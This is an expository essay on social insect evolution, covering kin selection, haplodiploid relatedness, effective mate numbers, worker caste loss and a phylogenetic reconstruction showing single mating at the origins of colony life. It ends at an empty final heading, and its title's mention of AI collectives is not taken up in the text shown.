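# Multiple mating and worker sterility in social insects: which came first, and whether the order holds for AI collectives

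## Queens, their mates and relatedness in the colony

Ants, honeybees, bumblebees and many wasps live in colonies where most females do not breed. One female, the queen, lays all or nearly all the eggs. The other females, the workers, are usually her daughters. They build and defend the nest, gather food and feed the brood. A honeybee colony has a single queen, around ten thousand workers and several hundred males (drones), according to *Methods to estimate breeding values in honey bees*.

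Biologists mostly explain the workers' help by kin selection. A gene that makes a worker help her mother can spread even if that worker leaves no offspring, because the siblings she raises are likely to carry copies of it. Kin selection works best when the helper and the young she raises are close relatives.

Honeybees seem at first to fit kin selection badly. Individual queens mate with an estimated 1 to 59 males, and with about 14 on average (Tarpy, Delaney and Seeley 2015, *Mating Frequencies of Honey Bee Queens (Apis mellifera L.)*). Most workers in a hive are therefore half-sisters who share only a mother, yet they spend their lives raising each other's siblings. Queens of some ants and wasps also mate with many males, and biologists at first thought this conflicted with kin selection (Stürup, Nash and colleagues 2014, *Sperm mixing in the polyandrous leaf-cutting ant Acromyrmex echinatior*).

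A honeybee queen mates only early in life. *Observation of the Mating Behavior of Honey Bee (Apis mellifera L.) Queens* reports that she makes between one and six mating flights over a couple of days. She stores the sperm and uses it for the rest of her life, so her colony gains no new fathers as it ages. Researchers count a queen's mates by comparing her daughters' DNA and inferring how many fathers they had.

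### Hamilton's rule

The British biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the kinship argument its mathematical form. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, defined a quantity, inclusive fitness, that counts an individual's effect on the reproduction of its relatives as well as its own reproduction, with each relative weighted by closeness of kinship. The condition for helping that came out of this work now carries his name. Helping can spread when

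*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper's own reproduction, *b* is the benefit to the relative's reproduction, and *r* is their relatedness: the degree to which the two share genes beyond the population average.

A worker has a more specific choice, between raising her mother's young and raising her own. For that case Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, writes the rule with a relatedness on each side:

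*b* × *r*(siblings) > *c* × *r*(offspring).

Here *b* is the number of extra siblings her help adds and *c* is the number of her own offspring she gives up. Rearranged, the condition is *b*/*c* > *r*(offspring)/*r*(siblings). She needs to add only slightly more siblings than the offspring she gives up if both are equally related to her, but more than twice as many if siblings are half as closely related.

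So everything turns on how closely related siblings are. In ants, bees and wasps the answer depends on an unusual way of determining sex.

### Haplodiploidy and the relatedness of siblings

Under haplodiploidy, fertilised eggs become females and unfertilised eggs become males. A female therefore has two copies of each gene, one from each parent, while a male has no father and only one copy, from his mother. All the sperm of one male are genetically identical because he has only one set of genes to pass on. A female who has never mated can still lay eggs, but they can only become sons.

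Olejarz, Allen and colleagues, in *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics*, derive the relatedness values from these facts. Pick one of a worker's genes at random and ask how likely it is that her sister has the same copy by recent descent. There is a probability of 1/2 that the gene came from the mother. The mother had two copies to choose from, so the sister received the same one with probability 1/2. There is also a probability of 1/2 that the gene came from the father, and then the sister certainly has it if she shares that father and does not have it from him otherwise. If the queen mated with *k* equally successful males, two daughters share a father with probability 1/*k*. Adding the two routes gives

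*r*(sisters) = 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/*k* = 0.25 + 0.5/*k*.

A worker is related to her brothers only through their mother, so *r*(brothers) = 0.25 however many mates the queen had. Her relatedness to her own sons or daughters would be 0.5. If the queen's brood is half female and half male, a worker's average relatedness to a sibling is the mean of the sister and brother values, 0.25 + 0.25/*k*. These values assume one queen per colony and no inbreeding.

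| Effective mates of the queen (*k*) | Sisters | Brothers | Average over both sexes | *b*/*c* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 1.82 |
| very large | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00 |

The relatedness values for males rest partly on a convention. A male has half as many gene copies as a female, so the fraction of genes they share depends on whether it is counted from the male or the female. In the second part of the 1964 paper, Hamilton paired each male gene with a blank that matches nothing. He admitted that this choice was arbitrary, but it makes a mother equally related to her sons and daughters, which fits their equal value to her when the sex ratio is at equilibrium.

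The table shows a relatedness of 0.75 between full sisters, higher than the 0.5 between a mother and her daughter. Hamilton thought this might explain why social life had evolved so many times in this group of insects. By his reckoning, a young female whose mother was still laying would do better to raise a sister than a daughter, until adding to the old nest became one and a half times as hard as starting a new one.

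That argument leaves out brothers. As Olejarz and colleagues recount, Robert Trivers and Hope Hare pointed out in 1976 that a worker who helps her mother raises both sexes, and her low relatedness to brothers cancels her high relatedness to sisters. Raising more females does not restore the advantage, because the more common sex then has proportionately lower reproductive success per individual. Termites also have workers, even though both sexes have two sets of genes and full siblings are related by 0.5 without haplodiploidy. *Gene dynamics of haplodiploidy favor eusociality in the Hymenoptera* dissents, arguing that haplodiploidy does favour the evolution of colonies with breeders and helpers (eusociality) in the ants, bees and wasps (the Hymenoptera). But the case for single mating requires only the 0.5 in the average column, which makes siblings as closely related to a worker as her own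 offspring, and does not depend on the 0.75 between sisters.

Most of the loss in relatedness comes with the first few extra mates. Going from one mate to two lowers relatedness between sisters from 0.75 to 0.50, half of the total possible drop, while going from ten mates to infinitely many lowers it by only another 0.05. The last column also has a ceiling, because a worker never needs to add more than about two siblings for each offspring she gives up, however many males the queen mates with. Hamilton made this point about the honeybee, using an estimate of eight mates, which gives a relatedness of 5/16 between sisters. He found it surprising that such elaborate altruism could persist among sisters so distantly related. His first suggestion was that an established colony might be productive enough to make up for even a twofold disadvantage.

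The average column applies only if a worker's own young would replace siblings of both sexes. An unmated worker can produce only sons, and Olejarz and colleagues consider the case in which those sons replace only the queen's sons. The worker then trades a brother (0.25) for a son (0.5), whatever the value of *k*. *k* matters only if her not laying eggs also lets the colony raise more sisters. The number of mates therefore has different effects on whether a female leaves to breed and on whether a worker who has stayed lays eggs.

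### Counting mates by their share of the offspring

Monandry means that a queen mates with one male, and polyandry means that she mates with several. The number of mates alone is a poor guide to relatedness in the colony because some males father far more of the offspring than others. Two daughters chosen at random are more likely to share a father when one male fathers most of the offspring.

The effective mate number corrects for this. It is the number of equally successful fathers that would give the relatedness found in the colony. To calculate it, square each father's share of the offspring, add the squares and divide one by the total. *Polyandry may mitigate the negative impact of reproductive interference among bumblebees* (Inokuchi, Inoue and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula and substitutes the result for *k* in the sister equation above.

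Suppose a queen mates with two males, and one fathers 80 per cent of her daughters and the other 20 per cent. The squares of these shares add up to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so *k* is 1/0.68, or about 1.47. Her daughters' average relatedness is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.59. If the two males had each fathered half of the daughters, *k* would be 2 and the average relatedness would be 0.50.

Hughes, Oldroyd and colleagues (2008) drew the usual line between low and high polyandry in *Ancestral Monogamy Shows Kin Selection Is Key to the Evolution of Eusociality*, a comparison of 267 species. Polyandry is low when the effective number of mates is between one and two, and high when it is above two. The queen in the example mated twice and has low polyandry. A queen with three mates can also have low polyandry. For example, if they father 70, 20 and 10 per cent of her offspring, the effective number is about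 1.85.

Colonies differ in how far the effective number of fathers falls below the actual number. In 15 colonies of the leaf-cutting ant *Acromyrmex echinatior*, Stürup and colleagues found an average of 6.07 fathers but only 3.88 effective ones, which is still well within the range of high polyandry. The North American bumblebee *Bombus impatiens* is close to single mating. Of the 19 wild colonies in *Mating frequency estimation and its importance for colony abundance analyses*, 16 had one father, two had two and one had three, and the average effective number was 1.075. Such a species is polyandrous in that some queens mate more than once, but the workers in a colony are nearly all full sisters.

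Honeybees are far above the threshold. Tarpy and colleagues genotyped 1,089 workers from 30 colonies in New York State, ten living wild in and around a forest and twenty in two nearby apiaries. The average effective number of mates was 17.4 in the wild colonies and 20.8 and 16.0 in the two apiaries, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. At an effective number of 16, two workers have about a 6 per cent chance of sharing a father, and their average relatedness is 0.28.

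These figures include a correction for sample size, and for honeybees the correction is large. In a small sample, chance makes some fathers look more successful than they are, so the uncorrected formula gives too low an estimate. With 36 workers per colony, roughly what Tarpy and colleagues had, it would typically give about 13 mates for a queen with 20 equal mates.

### The claim about order

Hamilton had a second suggestion about the honeybee, and it concerned timing. If queens began to mate with many males only after a distinct worker caste was firmly in place, he argued, the fall in relatedness would be little threat to the colony. He had almost no data on which queens mated with how many males. The later comparison of 267 species supplied them, and the claim that came out of it can be put like this:

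Among the ants, bees and wasps whose mating habits biologists have measured, high polyandry (more than two effective mates) occurs only in lineages whose workers have lost the ability to mate. The workers lost this ability before high polyandry evolved or at the same time.

The words "or together with it" should stay in the claim because the reconstruction behind it cannot always show which of the two events came first. The claim also covers only high polyandry, so a species whose queens occasionally take a second mate is not a counterexample, even if its workers can still mate.

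Workers in these lineages have lost totipotency, the ability to mate, produce both daughters and sons, and take over as the colony's main breeder. People often shorten all this to "worker sterility came before multiple mating", but "sterility" is the wrong word because a worker who cannot mate can still lay unfertilised eggs, which become sons under haplodiploidy. Davies and Gardner (2018), in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, likewise treat the origin of an unmated worker caste and the later evolution of sterility within it as separate events.

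Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers*, sorted 546 ant species by which offspring their workers are physically able to produce. Workers can produce no offspring at all in 42 per cent of the species. In another 47 per cent they can produce sons but not daughters, so they are not sterile. In the remaining 11 per cent they can produce both.

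## What workers lost: mating ability, egg-laying and independence

A worker's anatomy is a poor guide to whether she reproduces in a living colony. Turner and colleagues recorded both. In 95 per cent of the 522 ant species for which they had data, workers produce no offspring while the colony has a working queen, and in the other 5 per cent they produce only sons. Almost every ant worker is therefore sterile in behaviour, even though the workers of most species are anatomically able to reproduce.

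The word "sterile" blurs four conditions that can occur separately:

- A worker could mate and breed but does not, usually because a queen or a dominant nestmate is present.
- A worker can no longer mate but can still have sons.
- A worker can produce no offspring at all.
- A worker cannot survive or start a nest without a colony, however fertile she is.

In the claim that worker sterility came before multiple mating, "sterility" means the loss of mating ability. The claim would be false if it meant complete sterility, because honeybee queens mate with many males and their workers can still lay eggs. If it meant only that workers are not currently breeding, the claim would have little content, since that is true of helpers in nearly every insect society.

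A species can come to depend completely on colony life while its helpers keep their full fertility. Some paper wasps found their nests in swarms and need workers to do it, yet a helper in such a colony may one day take over as the main breeder, as Turner points out in *The Evolution of Cooperation and Division of Labour in Insects*. Fertile queens can be dependent too, since a honeybee queen can lay up to 2,000 eggs a day but cannot start a nest without a swarm of workers.

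### The sperm store and the ovaries

A mated female stores sperm in her spermatheca, a small sac connected to the passage through which her eggs leave the body. She uses the sperm to fertilise the eggs that will become daughters. Her ovaries, which consist of narrow tubes called ovarioles, produce the eggs.

A worker can therefore lose the use of one organ and keep the other. *A Microsurgical Technique for Removing the Spermatheca of Bumblebee Females* reports that bumblebees without a spermatheca still laid unfertilised eggs, and that the operation had no significant effect on how long they lived. Honeybee workers are naturally in a similar position. Their ovaries still work, and they have the duct and muscular pump of a spermatheca, but the reservoir that would hold the sperm has degenerated.

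In a few groups of ants, workers have lost their ovaries as well. *Modeling evolutionary transitions in social insects* (Doebeli and Abouheif, 2016) gives fire ants and big-headed ants (*Pheidole*) as examples. It also describes ants whose workers have ovaries and lay eggs, but in which a developmental mechanism called reproductive constraint suppresses viable male embryos. Finding ovaries in such a worker therefore would not show that she could have sons. The workers' fat-filled eggs become food for the colony.

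### How a female becomes a worker

A female honeybee larva becomes a queen if workers feed it royal jelly, a glandular secretion, and a worker otherwise. Bumblebee females also develop into queens or workers as larvae, and queens are usually much larger, with no overlap in size. Castes can also differ without this size gap. In *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees, queens and workers eat identical diets as larvae and grow to similar sizes, but they differ in how many offspring they can produce.

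Many wasps do not develop into separate queen and worker forms. In *Ropalidia*, a genus of paper wasps, the older females lay eggs and the younger ones forage, so a female's role changes with her age. In *Polistes*, another genus of paper wasps, dominant and subordinate females have the same body plan, but the dominant females eat the subordinates' eggs and attack subordinates that try to lay.

Ants of the genus *Diacamma* fit neither pattern. Nestmates bite a pair of small appendages off a young adult's thorax, and she can never mate afterward. Her status depends on what other adults do to her, but it is as permanent as a honeybee worker's.

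### Hard cases

The table shows what workers in six groups can do. The bumblebee entry comes from experiments in which researchers gave workers the chance to mate.

| Workers | Can mate | Can have sons | Can have daughters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Polistes* paper wasps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Harpegnathos saltator* ants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bumblebees | Under some conditions | Yes | Only after mating |
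| Honeybees, most subspecies | No | Yes | Very rarely |
| Cape honeybees | No | Rarely | Yes, without mating |
| *Pheidole* ants | No | No | No |

Paper wasp (*Polistes*) helpers are fully totipotent, meaning they can perform every role in the colony, including reproduction, so a helper that never breeds may just have lacked the opportunity. Aggression from the dominant egg-layer makes a subordinate's ovaries shrink, but the change is reversible. If the dominant female disappears, the remaining females' ranks change and another mated female takes over the nest.

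Workers in some ant species have also kept the ability to mate and reproduce sexually. Workers that do so are called gamergates, and *Harpegnathos saltator* is a well-studied species that has them. When a colony loses its queen, the workers duel. The winners gradually develop active ovaries and begin to lay, and their median lifespan rises from 217 days to about 1,100. *Insulin signaling in the long-lived reproductive caste of ants* reports that researchers can reverse the change by placing gamergates in a colony with established breeders. The gamergates turn back into workers, and their median lifespan falls to 188 days. Some other species, such as *Dinoponera quadriceps*, have no queen caste, and gamergates do all the breeding. Turner describes these systems as probably resulting from a later loss of the queen caste.

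Gamergates also show that workers can look different from queens and still be able to mate. Doebeli and Abouheif describe an early stage of ant evolution with winged queens and wingless workers, in which the workers could still mate and lay both male and female eggs. Workers lost the ability to mate later, in a separate step.

Honeybee workers are the standard example of lost egg-laying. Chemical signals from the queen and the brood normally keep their ovaries inactive. If the queen dies, some workers begin to lay, but their eggs become males, which do no work, so the colony cannot replace its workforce. *Reproductive parasitism by worker honey bees suppressed by queens* describes the workers' contribution to reproduction as small in European honeybees and considerable in African ones, where many workers lay despite the queen's signals.

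Workers of the Cape honeybee, a subspecies from the far south of South Africa, also lay unfertilised eggs. More than 99 per cent of these become daughters, compared with fewer than 1 per cent in normal honeybee populations, according to *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees*. Each daughter gets both sets of genes from the egg. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs, leaves four products in a newly laid egg, and three of them normally disappear. In these eggs, two of the four fuse instead, as if one were a sperm, as Oldroyd, Aamidor and colleagues (2018) explain in *Viable Triploid Honey Bees (Apis mellifera capensis) Are Reliably Produced*.

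Some Cape workers live as parasites. They invade colonies of a neighbouring subspecies, develop active ovaries and a queen-like scent, and lay eggs there. The host queen disappears and the colony eventually dies. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* traces the infestation to a single worker, whose nearly identical descendants now live across about 275,000 square kilometres and destroy thousands of colonies a year.

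A Cape worker of this kind has daughters and becomes the main breeder, which is most of what totipotency means, but she has still lost totipotency because she cannot mate. If having daughters were the test, some workers of a species would count as totipotent and others would not. Few species raise this problem. *Parthenogenetic Reproduction in Strumigenys Ants* lists 16 ant species in which unmated females produce daughters, and Turner and colleagues left clonal species, about 1 per cent of their sample, out of their analyses.

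The most extreme loss is in ants whose workers have no ovaries. Researchers disagree about how common complete sterility is. Doebeli and Abouheif say workers have lost their ovaries in only a few of almost 300 ant genera, whereas Turner and colleagues say workers are completely sterile in 42 per cent of species. These figures are closer than they look, because genera without worker ovaries tend to contain more species than others, and because a worker with ovaries can also be sterile if none of her eggs can develop.

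### Bumblebee workers that mate

Bumblebees have distinct queens and workers, but *Unexpected worker mating and colony-founding in a superorganism* (Zhuang, Colgan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the workers can mate, which biologists until recently thought impossible. The team first artificially inseminated workers of three bumblebee species, and some workers of each species produced daughters. They then inseminated 30 workers and 30 queens of a fourth species, the buff-tailed bumblebee (*Bombus terrestris*), and 25 of the workers and 27 of the queens produced daughters. The workers' colonies passed through all the normal stages but were far smaller, averaging about 14 workers and 4 new queens, compared with about 137 workers and 39 new queens in the queens' colonies.

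That showed the spermatheca works. To find out whether workers would use it, Zhuang and colleagues offered males to workers with different histories. Of 90 workers kept alone for their first seven days as adults, 31 mated, while none of the 90 that spent those days in their home colony did. In another experiment, they returned newly emerged workers to the nest for a set time, then isolated them until they were five days old. Of the workers that spent no time in the nest, 40 of 90 mated, compared with 6 of 90 after 12 hours there and none after 24 hours. Contact with an egg-laying queen also stopped mating completely, while a queen behind a wire mesh did not.

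Whether this happens in nature is much less certain. When the researchers removed the queens from 15 colonies in semi-field conditions, 11 workers from seven colonies mated, but most died within a day. One survivor, moved to a box with workers and pupae from her colony, laid eggs that produced a new queen. Nobody knows how often wild workers get this far. These matings also make it doubtful that a day in the nest permanently removes the ability to mate, since the workers that mated had presumably lived in their colonies for longer.

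Bumblebee queens mostly mate once, so bumblebees are not a counterexample to the claim about order. Yellowjacket wasps could be a bigger problem for it, because their workers also have an intact spermatheca and queens in the genus *Vespula* mate with many males. If yellowjacket workers could mate under the right conditions, they would still have the ability but not use it in a normal colony. Zhuang and colleagues call for the same kind of study in these wasps.

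### Three meanings of "irreversible"

Biologists often call the loss of mating ability irreversible. This can mean that an individual worker cannot regain the ability, that workers in her lineage cannot evolve it again, or that the lineage cannot abandon colony life. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

Whether an individual worker can become a breeder later depends on the species. An adult honeybee worker cannot grow a sperm reservoir, and a mutilated *Diacamma* worker cannot regrow her appendages. But a *Harpegnathos* worker can become a breeder and then a worker again, and a paper wasp can wait and inherit the nest.

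To find out whether species with unmated workers can have descendants whose workers mate, researchers have to compare many species on a family tree. Turner and colleagues did this for ants and inferred that workers have regained the ability to mate several times. The fixed anatomy of living honeybee workers does not answer the question, because any such change would come through the development of later generations.

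Reversing colony life would mean returning to females that live and breed alone. Ants whose workers regained mating have not done this, because a gamergate still lives among nestmates that forage and raise her brood. Neither have ants that became social parasites, which lost their own workers but rely on those of another species. A lineage could therefore be unable to leave colony life but still able to regain workers that mate.

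### Physical castes as the point of no return

In *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, Boomsma and Gawne (2018) argue that the evolution of lifelong castes is irreversible in a lineage. They draw on the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler, who in 1911 compared an ant colony to an animal's body. The queen corresponds to the germ line, the cells that give rise to the next generation, and the workers to the rest of the body. Boomsma and Gawne use "superorganism" only for colonies in which every female belongs for life to one of two physically distinct castes and the workers never mate.

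Boomsma and Gawne argue that where castes differ only in behaviour, all females develop in the same way and can change roles as circumstances change. As long as helpers can still mate and raise offspring of both sexes, some will do so whenever they get the chance. Physically distinct castes need separate developmental pathways, which evolve only if selection favours full-time helping without interruption over a huge number of generations. Each caste then evolves to fit the other, with the queen becoming more specialised for laying and the workers for everything else, until neither can do the other's job. Boomsma and Gawne find that behavioural castes always came before physical ones, and they report no case of a lineage returning to purely behavioural castes.

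They separate this commitment from dependence on colony life. In their scheme, a lineage may first have females that can breed with or without helpers. It may then reach a stage where females can breed only in a colony, but at least some helpers can still become breeders. The lineage passes the point of no return only when all workers remain unmated for life. High polyandry is one of several changes that come after that point.

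Boomsma and Gawne count honeybees as superorganisms even though workers kill their brothers and queens kill younger queens, because their test does not include conflict within the colony. On their account, paper wasps fight over who gets to breed, while workers that can never mate have conflicts mostly over how the colony divides its resources among the young it raises.

This is why Boomsma and Gawne object to the word "eusociality". The entomologist Suzanne Batra introduced the term in 1966 for small colonies of ground-nesting bees, without physical castes, in which a founding female lives and works with her grown daughters. In 1971 Edward O. Wilson widened it to any species with cooperative care of the young, a division of labour in reproduction, and overlapping adult generations. Paper wasps and honeybees both qualify, so the category includes species on either side of the change that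 Boomsma and Gawne consider decisive. They compare this to classing whales with fish because both swim. They also reject the question of what explains the evolution of eusociality, arguing that selection acts on traits such as an unmated worker caste and cannot act on a category that combines several of them.

The complaint seems right, because whether single mating came before "eusociality" depends on whether the term includes helpers that can still mate. Turner makes a similar criticism and recommends describing species by their individual traits. Doing so also raises a problem for Boomsma and Gawne, who treat physical castes and lifelong unmatedness as two sides of one change, because some species have one trait without the other. *Harpegnathos* has physical castes and workers that can mate, whereas the beetle *Austroplatypus incompertus* has no physical castes but has helpers that stay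 unmated for life. Bumblebees have physical castes, yet a worker can found a colony if she is isolated early enough.

Boomsma and Gawne define a major evolutionary transition as irreversible. They acknowledge that some ants have since lost or modified a caste, but call these cases secondary reductions and deny that any of them is a return to the ancestral state. If every apparent reversal is classed this way, no observation could count against the claim. They do say that irreversibility should be an explicit assumption open to testing. The fair test is whether workers that can mate ever evolved from workers that could not, and the later ant results go against irreversibility.

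*Major Evolutionary Transitions in Social Insects, the Importance of Worker Sterility* (2021) sets a stricter criterion. It accepts a transition only where workers can have no offspring of their own, because only then does a worker's entire genetic success depend on the colony's. *Pheidole* ants meet this criterion, but honeybees do not. The paper also argues that "loss of totipotency" is a poor criterion for termites. In many species, termite workers can no longer develop into winged adults that leave and found colonies, but they still commonly breed inside the nest where they hatched.

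That objection does not give a better criterion for studying queen mating in ants, bees and wasps, although it has force for termites, and a worker who can have sons does have a reproductive interest of her own. A daughter who can mate could leave and found a family or replace her mother, and either way she could raise offspring of both sexes. A daughter who can only lay unfertilised eggs can do neither, apart from rarities such as the Cape honeybee. She can still compete with the queen, but only over who produces the males.

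## The comparison of 267 species

Nobody can observe whether workers stopped mating before queens took many mates, because the species involved died out long ago. The order has to be inferred from living species and the family tree that connects them. Hughes and colleagues tried this in 2008 with 267 species of ants, bees and wasps, and the claim about order rests mainly on their result. They were more interested in settling a dispute over whether kinship had anything to do with the origin of insect colonies.

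### Wilson's rival account

Their opponent was Edward O. Wilson, who promoted kin selection in his books of the 1970s and later turned against it. In the Harvard Gazette's *How ant and human societies might grow* (2005), he argued that females who are not closely related can start a colony as long as they share genes that favour cooperation. He and his co-author Bert Hölldobler cited a carpenter bee whose females nest in pairs, one as queen and the other as worker. The worker usually stays if she is unrelated to the queen and leaves if she is related, the opposite of what kin selection would predict.

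The full argument in Wilson's *One Giant Leap* (2008) starts with a solitary female who has a nest worth defending and feeds her larvae bit by bit as they grow. Females of the solitary wasp *Ammophila pubescens* have to keep opening their burrows to bring in food, and cuckoo flies destroy many of their eggs. A second female on guard would presumably reduce the losses. Wilson proposed that one genetic change that kept grown offspring at the nest could turn such a family into a colony, and that colonies then outcompeted females living alone. The offspring would not need to evolve a division of labour from scratch. When researchers forced solitary bees to share a nest, the bees divided the foraging, tunnelling and guarding between them.

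The members of these first colonies would have been close relatives because they were one mother's offspring. Wilson thought this was a by-product of staying at home, not the reason helping spread. He pointed out that relatedness is low in some living species with simple societies. It averages 0.21 among unmated females of the hover wasp *Eustenogaster fraterna*, which is lower than between half-sisters who share only a mother, and 0.31 among nestmates of another hover wasp, *Parischnogaster mellyi*.

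Hughes and colleagues drew two predictions about mating from the dispute. If kin selection mattered, each queen should have mated with only one male when colonies first evolved, and high polyandry should normally have appeared only after workers lost totipotency. If relatedness was unimportant, there was no reason to expect either pattern.

Evidence that females mated with many males when colonies first evolved would have counted strongly against kin selection, whereas Wilson's account works equally well with one mate or several. Single mating at the origin therefore counts against Wilson's account only to the extent that single mating would be surprising if kinship did not matter.

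### Reconstructing an ancestor's traits

Ancestral state reconstruction infers the traits of extinct ancestors from those of their living descendants. *Ancestral Reconstruction* (Joy, Liang and colleagues, 2016) describes the main versions. All of them start with a family tree, with living species at the tips and common ancestors where branches meet.

The simplest version, maximum parsimony, selects the history with the fewest changes. Suppose that among four wasp species, A and B are each other's closest relatives, and so are C and D. Queens of A mate with many males, while queens of B, C and D mate with one. If the common ancestor of all four was monandrous, a single change on the branch leading to A is enough. If it was polyandrous, at least two changes are needed, one on the branch leading to B and one on the branch leading to C and D. Parsimony therefore favours a monandrous ancestor.

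Counting changes ignores branch lengths and gives no measure of confidence. Hughes and colleagues used maximum likelihood, which deals with both problems. It assumes that a trait switches between states at random at some rate, so a change is more likely on longer branches. It then calculates how probable the living species' traits would be under each possible state of the ancestor.

The four wasps can show how this works. Say that on every branch of the tree there is a 10 per cent chance that the lineage ends in a different state from the one in which it began. The pair A and B is uninformative, because it contains one species of each kind and is equally probable whatever the ancestor was like. The calculation depends on C and D, which are both monandrous. If their immediate ancestor was monandrous, the chance of that outcome is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and if it was polyandrous, the chance is 0.1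 × 0.1 = 0.01. One branch further back, the two possibilities for the ancestor of all four species give

monandrous: 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.73

polyandrous: 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09.

If both states were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the ancestor was monandrous is 0.73/(0.73 + 0.09), or about 0.89. Raising the chance of change per branch from 10 to 30 per cent lowers this to about 0.64 for the same living species, because living species are weaker evidence of a distant ancestor's state when the trait changes more often.

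Queen mating frequency seems to change slowly enough for the method to be worth using, at least in ants. *Larger colony sizes favoured the evolution of more worker castes in ants*, a later comparison, estimates that about 89 per cent of the variation in queen mating frequency follows the family tree, and gives this as a reason to think ancestral values can be estimated fairly accurately.

Reconstructions are also less reliable for older ancestors, as Joy and colleagues explain, and one based on a single tree carries over any mistakes in that tree. A reconstruction can also fail if a trait has tended to evolve in one direction. In one experiment, researchers bred a virus in the laboratory along a branching tree, so they knew the real ancestor. The clear patches that the virus makes in a layer of bacteria had generally shrunk over time, and parsimony methods could not recover their original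 size from the final generation alone.

If there was a similar trend in insects, with queens in many lineages independently switching from many mates to one, single mating would look older than it is. Researchers usually turn to fossils for this problem, but fossils are little help here because, although they can preserve a wingless worker, they don't show how many males her mother mated with.

### Single mating at the origin of colonies

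Colonies with queens and workers evolved nine times in the ants, bees and wasps, by the count Hughes and colleagues used. They had mating data for eight of these lineages. Their 267 species are about 2 per cent of all species that live this way, so most species are represented only by relatives. Queens are monandrous in most of the sampled species and show low polyandry in about a quarter. High polyandry occurs in nine separate branches of the evolutionary tree.

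The table gives the results for each lineage. Corbiculate bees carry pollen in baskets on their hind legs and include honeybees, bumblebees and stingless bees.

| Lineage | Species living in colonies | Probability that single mating was not ancestral | Probability that high polyandry was ancestral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphecid wasps | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Sweat bees: *Augochlorella* and *Augochlora* | Many of 140 | 0.0014 | < 0.0001 |
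| Sweat bees: *Halictus* | Most of 217 | 0.0014 | < 0.0001 |
| Sweat bees: *Lasioglossum* | Most of 544 | 0.003 | < 0.0001 |
| Corbiculate bees | About 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.0007 |
| Hover wasps | About 50 | 0.0026 | < 0.0001 |
| Paper wasps, yellowjackets and hornets | About 860 | 0.043 | < 0.0001 |
| Ants | About 12,000 | 0.034 | 0.0007 |
| Allodapine bees | Not given | No data | No data |

Single mating is the most likely ancestral state in all eight lineages with data. The evidence is weakest for the paper wasps and their relatives, with about a 1 in 23 chance that the ancestor did not mate singly, and for the ants, with about a 1 in 29 chance. The ants also show the most changes in mating system, which makes their ancestor harder to reconstruct. If the eight probabilities were independent, the chance that single mating was ancestral in every lineage would be about 90 per cent. They are not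 independent, because they all rely on the same method and evolutionary tree, and each assumes that both are correct.

The last column matters more for the kinship argument. Nearly all the remaining doubt about the wasps and ants is about whether the ancestral queen sometimes mated with a second male. Even if she did, she would have had fewer than two effective mates, so her daughters' average relatedness would still have been above 0.5. The chance that any of these lineages began with high polyandry is below 1 in 1,000.

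Single mating keeps relatedness high only if one queen breeds, so Hughes and colleagues also reconstructed how many queens bred at the same time. One breeding queen was the ancestral state for the corbiculate bees, the hover wasps, the paper wasp lineage and the ants, with a probability of error of 0.006 or less in each. The result for *Lasioglossum* was uncertain (0.069). This check is less thorough than the main analysis because they chose species for the mating data.

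The comparison also does not fully answer Wilson's point about hover wasps. Their ancestral queens mated with only one male, and usually only one female breeds at a time, but when a breeder dies another replaces her. A helper may then be raising the offspring of a sister or a more distant relative. Hughes and colleagues argue that relatedness falls less when females breed one after another than when several breed at once. That is probably right in general, but the relatedness of 0.21 in *Eustenogaster* shows that a succession of breeders can still leave nestmates only distantly related.

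Wilson objected that the comparison lacked data on many lineages that never evolved colony life, as Scientific American reported in *Monogamy Is Responsible for the Evolution of Bees*. Olejarz and colleagues later raised the related objection that single mating at the origins of colony life would be unsurprising if most ancestral species in the group mated once anyway. Hughes and colleagues had acknowledged that they could not tell whether single mating was already present in the solitary ancestors or evolved together with colony life.

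The reconstruction has lasted better than the dispute around it. *Role specialization and reproductive division of labour at the origin of eusociality*, a recent paper on how helping began, still treats high relatedness as likely in the ancestors of social ants, bees and wasps.

The missing lineage, the allodapine bees, would be interesting to add. They belong to the xylocopine subfamily, in which social life dates back to the mid-Cretaceous. Yet *A Mid-Cretaceous Origin of Sociality in Xylocopine Bees* finds only two origins of true worker castes in the subfamily. Mating data from its social species without such castes could show whether their queens stayed monandrous throughout that time.

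### Termites and other animals

Hughes and colleagues also reviewed the evidence on colonies outside the ants, bees and wasps. It was much thinner, and they did not run a reconstruction on it. Social thrips and social snapping shrimps normally mate with one partner. In social aphids, a single female produces the colony without mating. Two species of mole rat show low polyandry. For the beetle *Austroplatypus incompertus*, whose helpers stay unmated for life, single mating seemed probable, but nobody had data.

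Termites are the most important of these groups, with about 2,800 species. Their queens generally mate with one male, though in a few species they mate with a small number. A termite king lives in the nest with the queen, whereas a male ant or bee contributes only sperm, which the queen stores. Vargo (2019), in *Diversity of Termite Breeding Systems*, confirms that a single king and queen start most colonies. In some species they remain the only breeders for the colony's life. In others their descendants take over and inbreed, and some colonies have several unrelated breeders because a group founded them or two colonies merged.

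In some termite species, the queen produces her replacements without a father. *Widespread occurrence of asexual reproduction in higher termites of the Termes group* reports this ability in at least four genera and suggests that the old idea of a single pair mating for life may be obsolete for the higher termites. But a replacement queen produced this way carries only the first queen's genes, so if she mates with the original king, their brood still descends from the two founders alone.

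These groups fit the first prediction fairly well. They cannot test the second, because none of them has known cases of high polyandry.

### Worker mating and polyandry

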